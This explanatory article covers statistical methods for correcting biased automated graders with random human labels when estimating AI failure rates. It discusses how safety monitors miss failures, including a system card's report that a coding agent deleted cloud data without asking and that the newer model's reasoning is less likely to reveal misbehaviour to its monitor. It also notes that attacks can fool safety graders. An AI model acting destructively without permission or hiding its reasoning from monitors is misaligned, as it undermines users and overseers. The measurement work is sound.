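# Correcting automated grader scores with randomly chosen human labels to estimate AI failure rates

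## Failure rates, automated graders and the bias they introduce

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that count as failures, such as replies that help with a crime or misreport what a coding agent did. Developers, government testers and academic researchers publish these rates to compare models and to judge whether a model is fit for release. Because a rate often rests on tens or hundreds of thousands of outputs, a second AI model usually grades them instead of people. This automated grader is inexpensive, but it makes systematic mistakes. Statisticians can correct for these mistakes by having people grade a small random sample of the outputs and using the differences between the human and automated verdicts to adjust the grader's total. On average over repeated random samples, the corrected rate equals the rate that people would have found by grading every output.

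Some estimators of this kind start from a series of approximations whose error shrinks towards zero as they use more computation. Nobody has shown that language-model graders behave this way, and a stronger or more expensive grader may make the same kinds of errors as a weaker one. The central question is whether the correction still works without a guarantee that the grader's error would eventually reach zero.

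### What a failure rate measures

Let H be the human label of an output, which is 1 if the human grading procedure classifies the output as a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate, θ, is the average of H over a stated population of prompts and the model's outputs for them. H counts as the truth by definition, although human graders also make mistakes.

The choice of population can change the measured failure rate by a factor of hundreds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for OpenAI's models on two populations. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, graders found harassment in about 0.07% of GPT-5.1's replies. On difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models, the unsafe share in the same category was 29.4%. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations. Even the ordinary traffic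 excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Human grading is expensive and time-consuming, according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the volume of evaluations keeps growing, so evaluators use models as graders. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to roughly 100,000 public conversations. A language model then checked all of the replies, about half a million, for 19 categories of misbehaviour. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw harmful output from it. Of these, 39 used a trained classifier as grader,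 35 used a language model with a prompt, and only 13 used human annotation, sometimes alongside automated grading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report published on 3 September 2026, gives a current example. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model regenerate the final turn of each. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, a level that includes deleting cloud data without asking the user. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73 of the same tasks (0.135%).

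In the section on this simulation, OpenAI reports little human checking. It states that severity 4 has only ever fired by mistake or in synthetic tests, which suggests that somebody reviewed those alarms, and it describes four of the cases flagged at severity 3. It does not give the share of flags that human reviewers upheld, or estimate how many failures the monitor missed. The lack of that estimate matters when comparing the models, because OpenAI reports elsewhere in the same document that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's failures.

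Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. They also compare the rates found in simulated conversations with those measured in real traffic, working largely in retrospect on models already released, and find a strong correlation (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But the same grader prompts produced both sets of rates, so the comparison tests how well the simulation matches real traffic but would not reveal a grader error common to both.

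### How grading errors turn into bias

Let G be the grader's verdict on an output, 1 for a failure and 0 for none. The grader can go wrong in two ways, and one number describes each:

- Sensitivity, r, is the probability that the grader flags an output that humans call a failure. It misses the remaining share, 1 − r.
- The false positive rate, f, is the probability that the grader flags an output that humans do not call a failure.

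The grader-reported rate, p, is the share of all outputs that the grader flags. Among N outputs, Nθ are failures, and the grader flags a share r of them. The other N(1 − θ) outputs are not failures, and the grader flags a share f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Subtracting the true rate leaves the bias of the grader-reported rate:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ.

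The bias is the share of outputs wrongly flagged as failures minus the share that are missed failures. The grader overstates the failure rate when false flags outnumber misses and understates it when there are more misses. The two cancel out at θ = f / (f + 1 − r). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for graders that mark answers as correct. In its example, a grader that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is higher.

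Even if r and f stay fixed, a grader's bias changes with θ, the rate the evaluator is trying to find, so the evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the formula for θ, though estimating r and f has its own difficulties.

### A running example

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 outputs at random from its traffic. The true failure rate is 1%, and the sample happens to contain exactly 1,000 failures, but the developer does not know this. It can use a cheap automated grader, a more expensive one, or people, and it can afford to have people grade 2,000 of the outputs.

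| | Cheap grader | Dearer grader | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per output | $0.001 | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost of grading all 100,000 | $100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Sensitivity (r) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 by definition |
| False positive rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 by definition |
| Failures caught | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Failures missed | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| False flags | 1,980 | 495 | 0 |
| Reported rate | 2.88% | 1.445% | 1% |
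| Bias, in percentage points | +1.88 | +0.445 | 0 |
| Agreement with humans | 97.9% | 99.5% | 100% |

The automated grader catches nine failures in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless output in fifty, which is respectable by most standards. But it flags almost three times as many outputs as actually fail. There are 99 harmless outputs for every failure, so wrongly flagging 2% of them adds about two false flags per failure. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of flags that are false.

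The distortion also makes improvements look smaller. If the developer retrained the model and halved its failure rate to 0.5%, the rate measured by the grader would fall by only about 15%, from 2.88% to 2.44%.

Refinement means switching to a stronger or more expensive grader in the hope of reducing bias. In the example, a grader that costs fifty times as much reduces the bias from 1.88 points to 0.445. Its estimate of the failure rate is still 44% too high, and these two results give no reason to expect that a third grader, at fifty times the price again, would eliminate the bias.

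### Bias and standard error

An estimate can differ from the true value because of bias, random error, or both. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the sampling and the true value. Its standard error is the typical distance between a single estimate and that average. An estimator with zero bias is called unbiased, but any one of its estimates can still be far from the true value.

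For a share p measured on n randomly drawn outputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example, with 100,000 outputs from the cheap grader, the standard error is 0.053 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is about 2.78% to 2.98%, which is narrow but far from the true rate of 1%. With a million outputs, the standard error falls to 0.017 points and the interval narrows to between 2.85% and 2.91%. The bias is still 1.88 points, because n does not appear in the bias formula. The grader can make a false flag or a miss on each new output too, so a larger sample brings the measured share closer to p rather than to the true failure rate θ.

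Having people label 2,000 random outputs gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. It rests on about 20 failures, so its standard error is 0.22 percentage points, and a single attempt could easily come out at 0.7% or 1.3%.

A large sample is not enough to estimate a small failure rate accurately, because the grader can also make errors. Sheahan and Carroll note that one event in 100,000 samples corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Their calculation accounts only for sampling error. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would produce about ten events in the same sample, even if the model had never failed.

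Errors can cause bias even if they follow no pattern. A grader that flagged a random 2% of harmless outputs would also report a failure rate of 2.88%. If errors vary randomly from one run to the next, the developer can remove most of them by running the grader several times on each output and taking the majority verdict. But if the grader consistently misjudges a certain kind of output, it will make the same mistake on every run. UK AISI describes evidence that graders have systematic tendencies distinct from random noise, such as giving higher marks to outputs from models of their own family, to longer answers or to a particular style.

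### Why high agreement gives little protection

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety graders, observes that the usual way to validate one is to measure how often it agrees with human ratings on a fixed test set. The agreement rate, a, is the share of outputs on which G equals H. Every disagreement is either a false flag or a miss, so the shares of the two add up to 1 − a. The bias is the difference between these shares, so it can range from −(1 − a) to 1 − a.

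Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the bias can reach both extremes. It is +(1 − a) when every disagreement is a false flag, and −(1 − a) when every disagreement is a miss. A grader can reach the lower extreme only if there are enough failures to miss. At a true failure rate of 1%, it can understate the rate by at most one percentage point, but it can overstate it by much more. The cheap grader in the running example disagrees with humans on 2.08% of outputs, so its bias of 1.88 points is close to the maximum of 2.08.

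Agreement is especially uninformative when failures are rare. In the example, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with humans on 99% of the outputs, more than the cheap grader does, but its estimated failure rate would be zero.

The bias also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because a grader can overstate one model's failure rate and understate another's. Dorner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, an agreement rate of a guarantees the right ranking of two models only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − a). At 97.9% agreement, that threshold is 4.2 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't cover a comparison between models that fail 1% and 2% of the time.

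False flags and misses sometimes roughly cancel in practice, but this has to be measured for each grader, and recent measurements give little reason to assume it.

### Errors measured in real graders

The most direct evidence on safety graders comes from Wan and colleagues, who ran eight of them on the same 1,040 replies. Two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each replied to 520 harmful requests under an automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt. One author labelled all the replies under a guideline fixed beforehand and counted 48 (4.6%) as harmful. The calculation below uses the published counts of misses and false flags for four of the graders.

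| Grader | Missed (of 48) | False flags (of 992) | r | f | Reported rate | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.027 | 6.5% | +1.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.020 | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.045 | 5.6% | +1.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.006 | 3.2% | −1.4 |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has error rates close to those of the cheap grader in the running example. It agrees with the human labels on 97.8% of the replies, and the HarmBench classifier agrees on 97.4%. Yet Llama Guard 3 overstates the failure rate by about a third and the HarmBench classifier understates it by about a third, a difference that the agreement figures don't show.

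OpenAI Moderation misses 35 of the 48 harmful replies and is by far the worst of the four graders at telling harmful from harmless. Its overall failure rate is still the closest to the human one, because in this mix of replies the harmful ones it misses happen to be nearly offset by the harmless ones it flags. Its rates for the individual models are 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier reverses the order, with 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. Two research teams using different graders could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which model is safer, based on the same replies.

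These errors have identifiable causes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human did not, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The grader receives only the reply and flags it because of its topic. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies but only 5 of Llama-2's 22, so its sensitivity was about 0.38 on Llama-3 and 0.77 on Llama-2. The reported failure rate also depends on how scores are converted into verdicts. One grader gave marks from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% if a mark of 3 counted as a failure but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

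The study had only 48 harmful replies, so each sensitivity is uncertain by several points or more. One person assigned all the human labels, and others might draw the line between harmful and harmless differently. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit reference, not as ground truth. Some of the disagreement with these labels comes from different definitions of harmful. For a developer who wants the rate that its own human procedure would give, a different definition has the same effect as an error, because the grader is still measuring something else.

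*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how easily an evaluator can create such a bias by accident. The grader judged whether answers to questions about videos were correct, not whether they were safe. Its prompt contained four worked examples, each with a verdict of "yes" or "no". The researchers changed only these examples and kept the same 200 answers from each of two test sets, so the set-up isolates the cause well. Two human annotators labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

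With balanced examples, or with three "no" verdicts to one "yes", the share of answers that the grader accepted stayed within 2.5 points of the human share. With three "yes" verdicts to one "no", it rose to 86.0% on one test set, where humans accepted 56.5%, and to 83.0% on the other, where humans accepted 63.5%. On the first set, the grader wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, compared with 33 and 30 when the examples were mostly "no". With mostly "yes" examples, the grader agreed with humans slightly more often than it did in one of the balanced conditions (63.5% of answers against 59%), although its bias was about thirty times as large.

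Only one set of examples was "yes"-heavy, and it also differed from the others in the types of question it contained. A separate test with a single worked example found a smaller effect in the same direction. That supports the reading that the verdicts caused the jump, but the jump may be a different size in other graders. Nobody could tell from the grader's output alone whether its prompt had this effect.

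Attacks on the model can also cause grader errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected over 6,000 human labels on replies that several attacks had drawn from four open models, and found that safety graders' accuracy often fell close to chance. Attacks that generate a very large number of replies and keep the one a grader scores as most harmful were especially likely to select harmless replies that the grader had wrongly flagged. The labellers saw only replies that a first grader had already marked as harmful, so their labels can be used to study false flags but not to estimate the rate of missed harmful replies.

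Across these studies, r and f vary with the model under test, the attack, the topic and the wording of the grader's prompt. A validation figure from an earlier model or a different set of prompts is therefore a weak guide to the bias in a new evaluation. The developer in the running example would do better to use its 2,000 human labels on the outputs whose failure rate it wants to know.

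## The randomised correction with one grader and one human sample

The developer in the running example holds 100,000 verdicts from a biased grader and can pay for 2,000 human labels. The randomised correction combines the two, on condition that chance decides which outputs people see. It takes four steps:

1. Run the grader on all N outputs and record each verdict G.
2. For each output, toss a weighted coin that comes up heads with a known probability π, the selection probability. Write ξ = 1 for heads and ξ = 0 for tails.
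3. Send the outputs with ξ = 1 to people and record their labels H.
4. Give each output the value Z = G + (H − G)·ξ/π, and average Z over all N outputs.

Written as one formula, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [G + (H − G)·ξ/π].

Where the coin came up tails, the second part is zero and Z equals G, so the formula uses human labels only for the outputs that have them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, gave the estimator this form for any kind of machine prediction. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, applied it to the grading of AI outputs. They point out that H can come from any expensive rater, human or not, whose verdict the evaluator is willing to treat as the target. Here π is the same for every output, but it can differ between outputs if the developer knows each value.

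### One output worked by hand

With 2,000 labels for 100,000 outputs, π is 0.02 and 1/π is 50. Take a reply that explains how to dispose of old medicines safely. The grader flags it because of the topic (G = 1), and a human would pass it (H = 0). In 98 tosses out of 100 the coin comes up tails, nobody looks at the reply, and Z = 1. In the other two, a person labels it and

Z = 1 + (0 − 1) × 50 = −49.

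The average of Z over the possible tosses is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0, which is the human label.

The value of −49 failures makes sense as an entry in a running total, though not as a description of one reply. A person checks only one false flag in fifty on average, so each one checked has to cancel its own flag and those of 49 others that nobody checked. For a missed failure, Z is 0 when the coin comes up tails and 50 when it comes up heads, which averages to 1.

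The running example contains four kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Number | Z if not selected | Z if selected | Selected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, flagged | 900 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Failure, missed | 100 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,980 | 1 | −49 | 39.6 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 97,020 | 0 | 0 | 1,940.4 |

A human label doesn't change the estimate when it agrees with the grader. Each disagreement moves the estimate by 50/100,000, or 0.05 percentage points, down for a false flag and up for a miss. The grader-reported rate is 2.88%. Subtracting 39.6 × 0.05 for false flags and adding 2 × 0.05 for misses gives 1.00%, the true rate.

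That is the average outcome. A developer would report 0.68% if the 2,000 labels happened to include 45 false flags and one miss, or 1.38% if they included 33 false flags and three misses.

### Why the grader's quality does not enter the proof

For any given output, G and H are fixed numbers and only the coin is random. Its average is π. Therefore

E[Z] = G + (H − G)·E[ξ]/π = G + (H − G) = H,

and averaging over the N outputs gives E[θ̂] = E[H] = θ.

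G cancels in the first line of the proof. The sensitivity r and the false positive rate f never appear, so the result holds for the cheap grader, the more expensive one, and even a grader that answered every question backwards. The proof also doesn't depend on how a stronger grader would behave. If the bias stayed at 1.88 points however much the developer spent on refinement, the corrected estimate would still average 1%. Because people supply H directly, the estimate doesn't rely on an infinite series of corrections converging to the right value.

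The proof does need the selection to be random, with a probability that the developer knows and that is above zero for every output. If the developer saved effort by sending people only flagged outputs, the 100 missed failures would have no chance of selection, and the estimate would average 0.90% instead of 1%. If a reviewer picked whichever outputs looked interesting, the selection probability π would be unknown, so the developer couldn't divide by it.

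The grader's verdicts must also not depend on which outputs people labelled. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) attaches this condition to the survey version of the method. A developer can easily break it by accident. They may read the 2,000 human labels, rewrite the grader's prompt until the verdicts match them, grade everything again, and then use the same labels for the correction. In the extreme case, the new grader has memorised the labelled outputs and matches the human label on every one, so the correction is zero and the developer publishes the raw grader-reported rate with its bias intact. The developer can avoid this by finalising the grader before seeing the labels, or by tuning it on labels that are not used in the correction.

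A single correction can still increase the error. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, estimated voter turnout by race from surnames, which predict race imperfectly, and corrected the estimates by treating race as known for 20% of people. For white voters, the error fell from 0.96 percentage points to 0.02. For Black voters, the surname-based estimate happened to be only 0.10 points off, so the correction had little bias to remove and mostly added noise, raising the error to 0.18 points.

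### The standard error

The noise has two origins, and the variance (the square of the standard error) splits accordingly. Over repeated tosses, Z for a given output averages H. Since H differs between outputs, this contributes Var(H), which is θ(1 − θ) for a label that is 0 or 1. The coin adds its own variation. A coin with probability π has variance π(1 − π), and Z multiplies it by (H − G)/π, which gives (H − G)²(1/π − 1). Adding the two parts and dividing by N, because the estimate averages N independent values, yields

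Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(H) + E[(H − G)²]·(1/π − 1) ].

Zrnic and Candès give the same formula in a version that lets π vary.

The first term is the sampling error that would remain if people graded all N outputs. In the running example, it amounts to a standard error of only 0.03 percentage points. A developer can drop this term if they want the rate only for these 100,000 outputs, not for the traffic they came from.

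The second term is the variance added by having people label only some of the outputs. For 0/1 verdicts, (H − G)² is 1 when the grader and the human disagree and 0 otherwise, so E[(H − G)²] is the disagreement rate, regardless of the direction of the errors. The factor 1/π − 1 grows as people label a smaller share of the outputs. It is 49 at π = 0.02 and zero at π = 1, where the estimator becomes the plain average of the human labels.

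With the cheap grader, Var(H) is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the disagreement rate is 0.0208. The variance is

(0.0099 + 0.0208 × 49) / 100,000 ≈ 0.0000103,

and the standard error is its square root, 0.32 percentage points. Labelling 2,000 random outputs and ignoring the grader altogether gives 0.22. A grader that agrees with people on 98% of outputs has made the estimate worse.

The correction is noisier than human labels alone because it bases its estimate on a larger count of rare events. Both methods count events among about 2,000 human-labelled outputs, and each event is worth 0.05 points. With human labels alone, the events are failures. There are about 20 of them, and chance moves that count by about 4.5, or 0.22 points. With the correction, the events are disagreements between the grader and the human labels. There are about 42 of them, and chance moves that count by about 6.4, or 0.32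 points. The 18 failures the grader caught are no longer counted, but its 40 false flags are.

The comparison comes out the same way for any π below 1. An average of πN human labels has variance Var(H)/(πN). Subtracting this from the variance of the corrected estimate leaves

(1/N)(1/π − 1)(E[(H − G)²] − Var(H)),

whose sign depends only on the last bracket. The plain correction beats human labels alone if the grader disagrees with people less often than θ(1 − θ), which for rare failures is roughly the failure rate itself. The cheap grader misses that mark by a factor of two. At its present sensitivity it would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of harmless outputs instead of 2%. The dearer grader disagrees with people on 0.545% of outputs, well under the threshold, and brings the standard error down to 0.17 points.

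A grader that never flagged anything would contribute no information, but correcting its scores with the human sample would still give a smaller standard error (0.22 points) than correcting the cheap grader's.

The same grader can reduce the standard error on one population and increase it on another. In the replies that Wan and colleagues labelled, 4.6% were harmful, so θ(1 − θ) is 4.4%. Llama Guard 3 disagreed with the human on 2.2% of them and would reduce the standard error there, even though its error rates are close to those of the cheap grader, which increases it at a 1% failure rate. OpenAI Moderation disagreed on 7.7% and would increase the standard error. Its misses and false flags nearly cancel in the bias, but both add to the variance.

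*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* adjusts the threshold for costs. If a human label costs c_h and a grader verdict costs c_g, the grader is worth running only when the disagreement rate is below c_h/(c_h + c_g) times Var(H). With labels at $5 and verdicts at $0.001, that fraction is practically 1. For a grader that fails the test, the best fixed π is 1, meaning the developer draws fewer outputs and has people label all of them. Alternatively, the developer can avoid the loss by keeping the cheap grader and giving its scores a weight below 1.

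### From double sampling to language models

Survey statisticians worked on this trade-off decades before anyone graded text by machine. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman published a theory of double sampling, in which the investigator measures an inexpensive quantity on a large first sample and a costly one on a smaller second sample. Salerno and colleagues quote a 1943 paper by Bose on estimating a quantity "sometimes difficult or uneconomic to measure directly" from a related one that is easier to obtain. The failure rate roughly fits that description. According to Kuusela's *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* (2011), Neyman's theory became the central idea for the statisticians at the US Census Bureau who designed the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the American unemployment rate.

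Dividing by the selection probability came next. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, describes a scheme that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946, in which some of the people who ignore a postal questionnaire are interviewed in person and their answers are used to represent the rest of that group. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published the general estimator, which weights each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the grader never flags anything, G is 0 for every output and the randomised correction becomes their estimator, so the result is the same as having no grader.

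In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman added predictions through their difference estimator, which sums a prediction over the whole population and then adds the weighted prediction errors from the sample. This is exactly the randomised correction when the grader supplies the predictions and the weights are 1/π. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* repeats the estimator's main property, that it is unbiased however poor the predictions, and adds that its variance approaches that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when the predictions are weak. When failures are rare, however, the plain version's variance can be considerably higher than Horvitz–Thompson's, as it is with the cheap grader.

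People who run computer simulations arrived at the same arithmetic, which they call control variates. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they find a second quantity that is correlated with it and has a known average. They average the difference between the two, which varies less, and add the known average back. In evaluation, the second quantity is the grader's verdict, and its average is known because the grader is run on every item.

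Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) brought control variates to the evaluation of language systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Automatic graders were then formulas such as ROUGE, which scores a text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. The researchers collected 10,000 human judgments on systems that summarised news articles or answered questions, and combined them with the automatic scores, weighting each metric by how closely its scores tracked the human judgments.

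The method reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7–13%. There is also a proof that no unbiased estimator built from the same judgments and scores has a lower worst-case variance, given how much the human judgments vary and how strongly the scores correlate with them. A different formula of this kind would therefore not have made the saving large. The saving was small because the scores correlated weakly with human judgments of individual answers (0.31 for one of the question-answering systems) and the human judgments were themselves noisy. Scores from today's language-model graders can correlate much more strongly with human judgments.

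Chaganty and colleagues also show that the automatic scores help only if they cover many more outputs than people label. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate the scores' average from the same small sample, and the gain disappears.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to a wide audience in machine learning. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients as well as averages, and the researchers tried it on data from proteomics, astronomy, ecology and other sciences. *AutoEval Done Right* uses it to evaluate AI models, including language models that people had compared in pairs on the public site Chatbot Arena. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies it to surveys, where the method began. A model predicts the answers for everyone in a large file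 of people, and a survey of a few of them is used to correct the predictions.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, complains that this literature does not fully credit survey statistics. The formulas for averages are identical, which the 2023 paper mentions only in a sentence of its review of related work. More usefully, Mozer argues that PPI users could learn from the survey field's long experience in choosing which units to measure and checking where the predictions go wrong.

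### PPI: the correction with a fixed number of labels

In its plain form, PPI estimates an average from two samples. The grader scores N outputs in a large one. In a small one of n outputs, both the grader and people give a verdict. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of G over the N outputs) − (average of G − H over the n outputs).

The second average, called the rectifier in PPI, estimates the grader's bias, p − θ. In the running example, the grader-reported rate is 2.88% and the rectifier averages 1.88 percentage points.

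This is the randomised correction when the n labelled outputs are a random subset of the N and π = n/N. Each labelled output contributes (H − G)·(N/n) to a sum, which is then divided by N. The N cancels, leaving the average of H − G over the n labelled outputs. Zrnic and Candès therefore describe PPI as the special case of their estimator in which π is the same for every output.

Tossing a coin for each output produces 2,000 labels, give or take 44, and the formula divides by the expected 2,000 whatever the actual number. Plain PPI differs slightly in that it fixes the number of labels in advance. Every output still has probability n/N of selection, and the proof above doesn't require selections to be independent, so the estimate remains unbiased.

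Fixing the number of human labels also lowers the standard error, but only from 0.319 to 0.317 points, which is hardly worth the trouble. Mozer gives the variance for a fixed n as (1 − n/N)·S²/n, where S² is the variance of H − G across the outputs. S² equals the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias, 0.0208 − 0.0188² ≈ 0.0204.

Drawing a fixed number of labels is worth the trouble when the grader is badly biased. Suppose a grader scores outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives every output exactly 0.3 too much. With a fixed number of labels, every comparison with a human shows the same 0.3 error, so the correction is perfect. With coin tosses, a developer expecting 2,000 labels who happened to get 2,044 would subtract 0.3066 and end up 0.66 percentage points too low. Drawing exactly 2,000 is the better design unless the developer has to decide output by output which ones to label.

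The two samples in PPI may also be separate, with the labelled outputs lying outside the large pool. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse this case for 0/1 labels. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size and derive its exact variance:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/N + S²/n.

The first term appears because the grader-reported rate now comes from a separate sample, which has its own sampling error. With 98,000 outputs in the pool and a separate 2,000 labelled, the standard error is again 0.32 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same two terms to calculate their 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is about 0.64 points each way, compared with 0.44 for 2,000 human labels alone.

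When the developer draws the labelled outputs at random from the pool, the same verdicts enter both averages, and the grader's errors on the subset represent its errors on the whole pool. A developer who uses two separate samples has to assume that the errors on the labelled outputs are representative, and Mozer gives an example in which they are not. Providers often update language models without notice, so one version of a grader may score the labelled outputs and a later version the rest. The rectifier then measures the earlier version's bias, although the total comes from the later version.

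A related mistake can leave a comparison between two models biased even if all the sampling is random. An evaluator might collect human labels on both models' outputs, pool them into a single rectifier, and subtract it from both grader-reported rates. Because the same number is subtracted from both rates, it cancels in the difference, and the comparison is exactly as biased as before the correction. Mozer derives this for randomised experiments, where the two groups are treated and untreated participants. The remaining bias is the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups, and collecting more labels does not reduce it.

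The HarmBench classifier, which reversed the order of the two Llama models, shows how large that bias can be. A pooled correction would add the same amount to both models' reported rates, raising Llama-2's from 4.4% to 5.9% and Llama-3's from 1.9% to 3.4%. The overall average would be right, but Llama-3 would still look 2.5 points safer, when it is 0.8 points less safe according to the human labels. Giving each model its own human sample and rectifier removes the bias, but splits the 2,000 labels between the models.

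## Randomised truncation of a series of better approximations

The randomised correction relies on people to supply the exact value, H, for randomly selected outputs. Many simulation problems have no source of exact values. A bank may want the average payoff of a contract under a model in which prices move continuously, but a computer can only simulate prices at separate moments. A finer time grid brings the simulated average closer to the true one, but no grid reaches it. Randomised truncation removes this remaining bias using only approximations that the computer can finish calculating.

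Let Y be the quantity whose average, E[Y], the investigator wants. Let Y_1, Y_2, Y_3 and so on be approximations that cost more at every level and whose averages converge to E[Y]. Set Y_0 = 0 and write Δ_i = Y_i − Y_(i−1) for the change from one level to the next. The changes up to level n add up to Y_n, because every intermediate value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Taking averages and letting n grow gives

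E[Y] = E[Δ_1] + E[Δ_2] + E[Δ_3] + …

Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, and stopping at a fixed level m leaves a bias of E[Y_m] − E[Y]. The alternative is to choose the stopping level at random.

### The single-term and sum estimators

The single-term estimator needs a probability p_i for every level, with all of them adding up to 1. The computer draws a level R from these probabilities, works out the change at that level only, and reports

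Z = Δ_R / p_R.

Li and Liu (2018), in *A Multilevel Approach towards Unbiased Sampling of Random Elliptic Partial Differential Equations*, give the proof in one line. Level i comes up with probability p_i and then contributes Δ_i/p_i, so

E[Z] = Σ p_i · E[Δ_i]/p_i = Σ E[Δ_i] = E[Y].

The p_i cancel, just as π cancels in the randomised correction. Only the last step uses the fact that the averages converge to E[Y]. If they converged to some other number, Z would be an unbiased estimator of that number instead.

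The sum estimator keeps every change up to the random level and divides each one by the chance of getting that far:

Z_Σ = Δ_1/P(R ≥ 1) + Δ_2/P(R ≥ 2) + … + Δ_R/P(R ≥ R),

where the last denominator means the chance of reaching the level at which the draw stopped. The sum includes the change at level i with probability P(R ≥ i), so the average contribution of that level is again E[Δ_i].

Both proofs swap an average with an infinite sum, which is not always legitimate. Vihola (2015), in *Unbiased Estimators and Multilevel Monte Carlo*, sets out the conditions that Chang-han Rhee and Peter Glynn established for the single-term estimator:

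- The averages E[Y_i] converge to E[Y].
- The changes Δ_i are independent of each other, and each has the average E[Y_i] − E[Y_(i−1)].
- Every p_i is above zero, and the draw of R is independent of the changes.
- The sum of E[Δ_i²]/p_i over all levels is finite.

The sum in the last condition equals E[Z²], so the variance of Z is that sum minus the square of E[Y]. The sum estimator has a similar condition, which depends on how the levels are calculated. If the computer calculates all levels from the same random inputs, so that Δ_i is Y_i − Y_(i−1), then the sum of E[(Y_(i−1) − Y)²]/P(R ≥ i) must be finite. If it calculates the changes independently, the numerator becomes the variance of Δ_i plus the squared bias of the previous level, (E[Y] − E[Y_(i−1)])².

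### The squeeze between variance and cost

To be practical, a single-term draw needs a finite expected computing time as well as a finite variance. If computing Δ_i takes time c_i, the expected time per draw is the sum of p_i·c_i.

The two requirements conflict over the size of p_i. Deep levels take a lot of computation, so the computer should rarely visit them. But when it does visit one, it divides Δ_i by a tiny p_i, and the result can be enormous unless Δ_i is even smaller.

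Suppose the cost doubles at each level and the average squared change, E[Δ_i²], shrinks in proportion to 2^(−βi) for some rate β. If p_i is proportional to 2^(−ξi), the terms of the variance sum are proportional to 2^((ξ−β)i), and the sum is finite only if ξ is less than β. The terms of the cost sum are proportional to 2^((1−ξ)i), and that sum is finite only if ξ is greater than 1. A suitable ξ therefore exists only if β is greater than 1, so the squared changes must shrink faster than the cost grows.

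A cleverer choice of probabilities can't get round this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any p_i,

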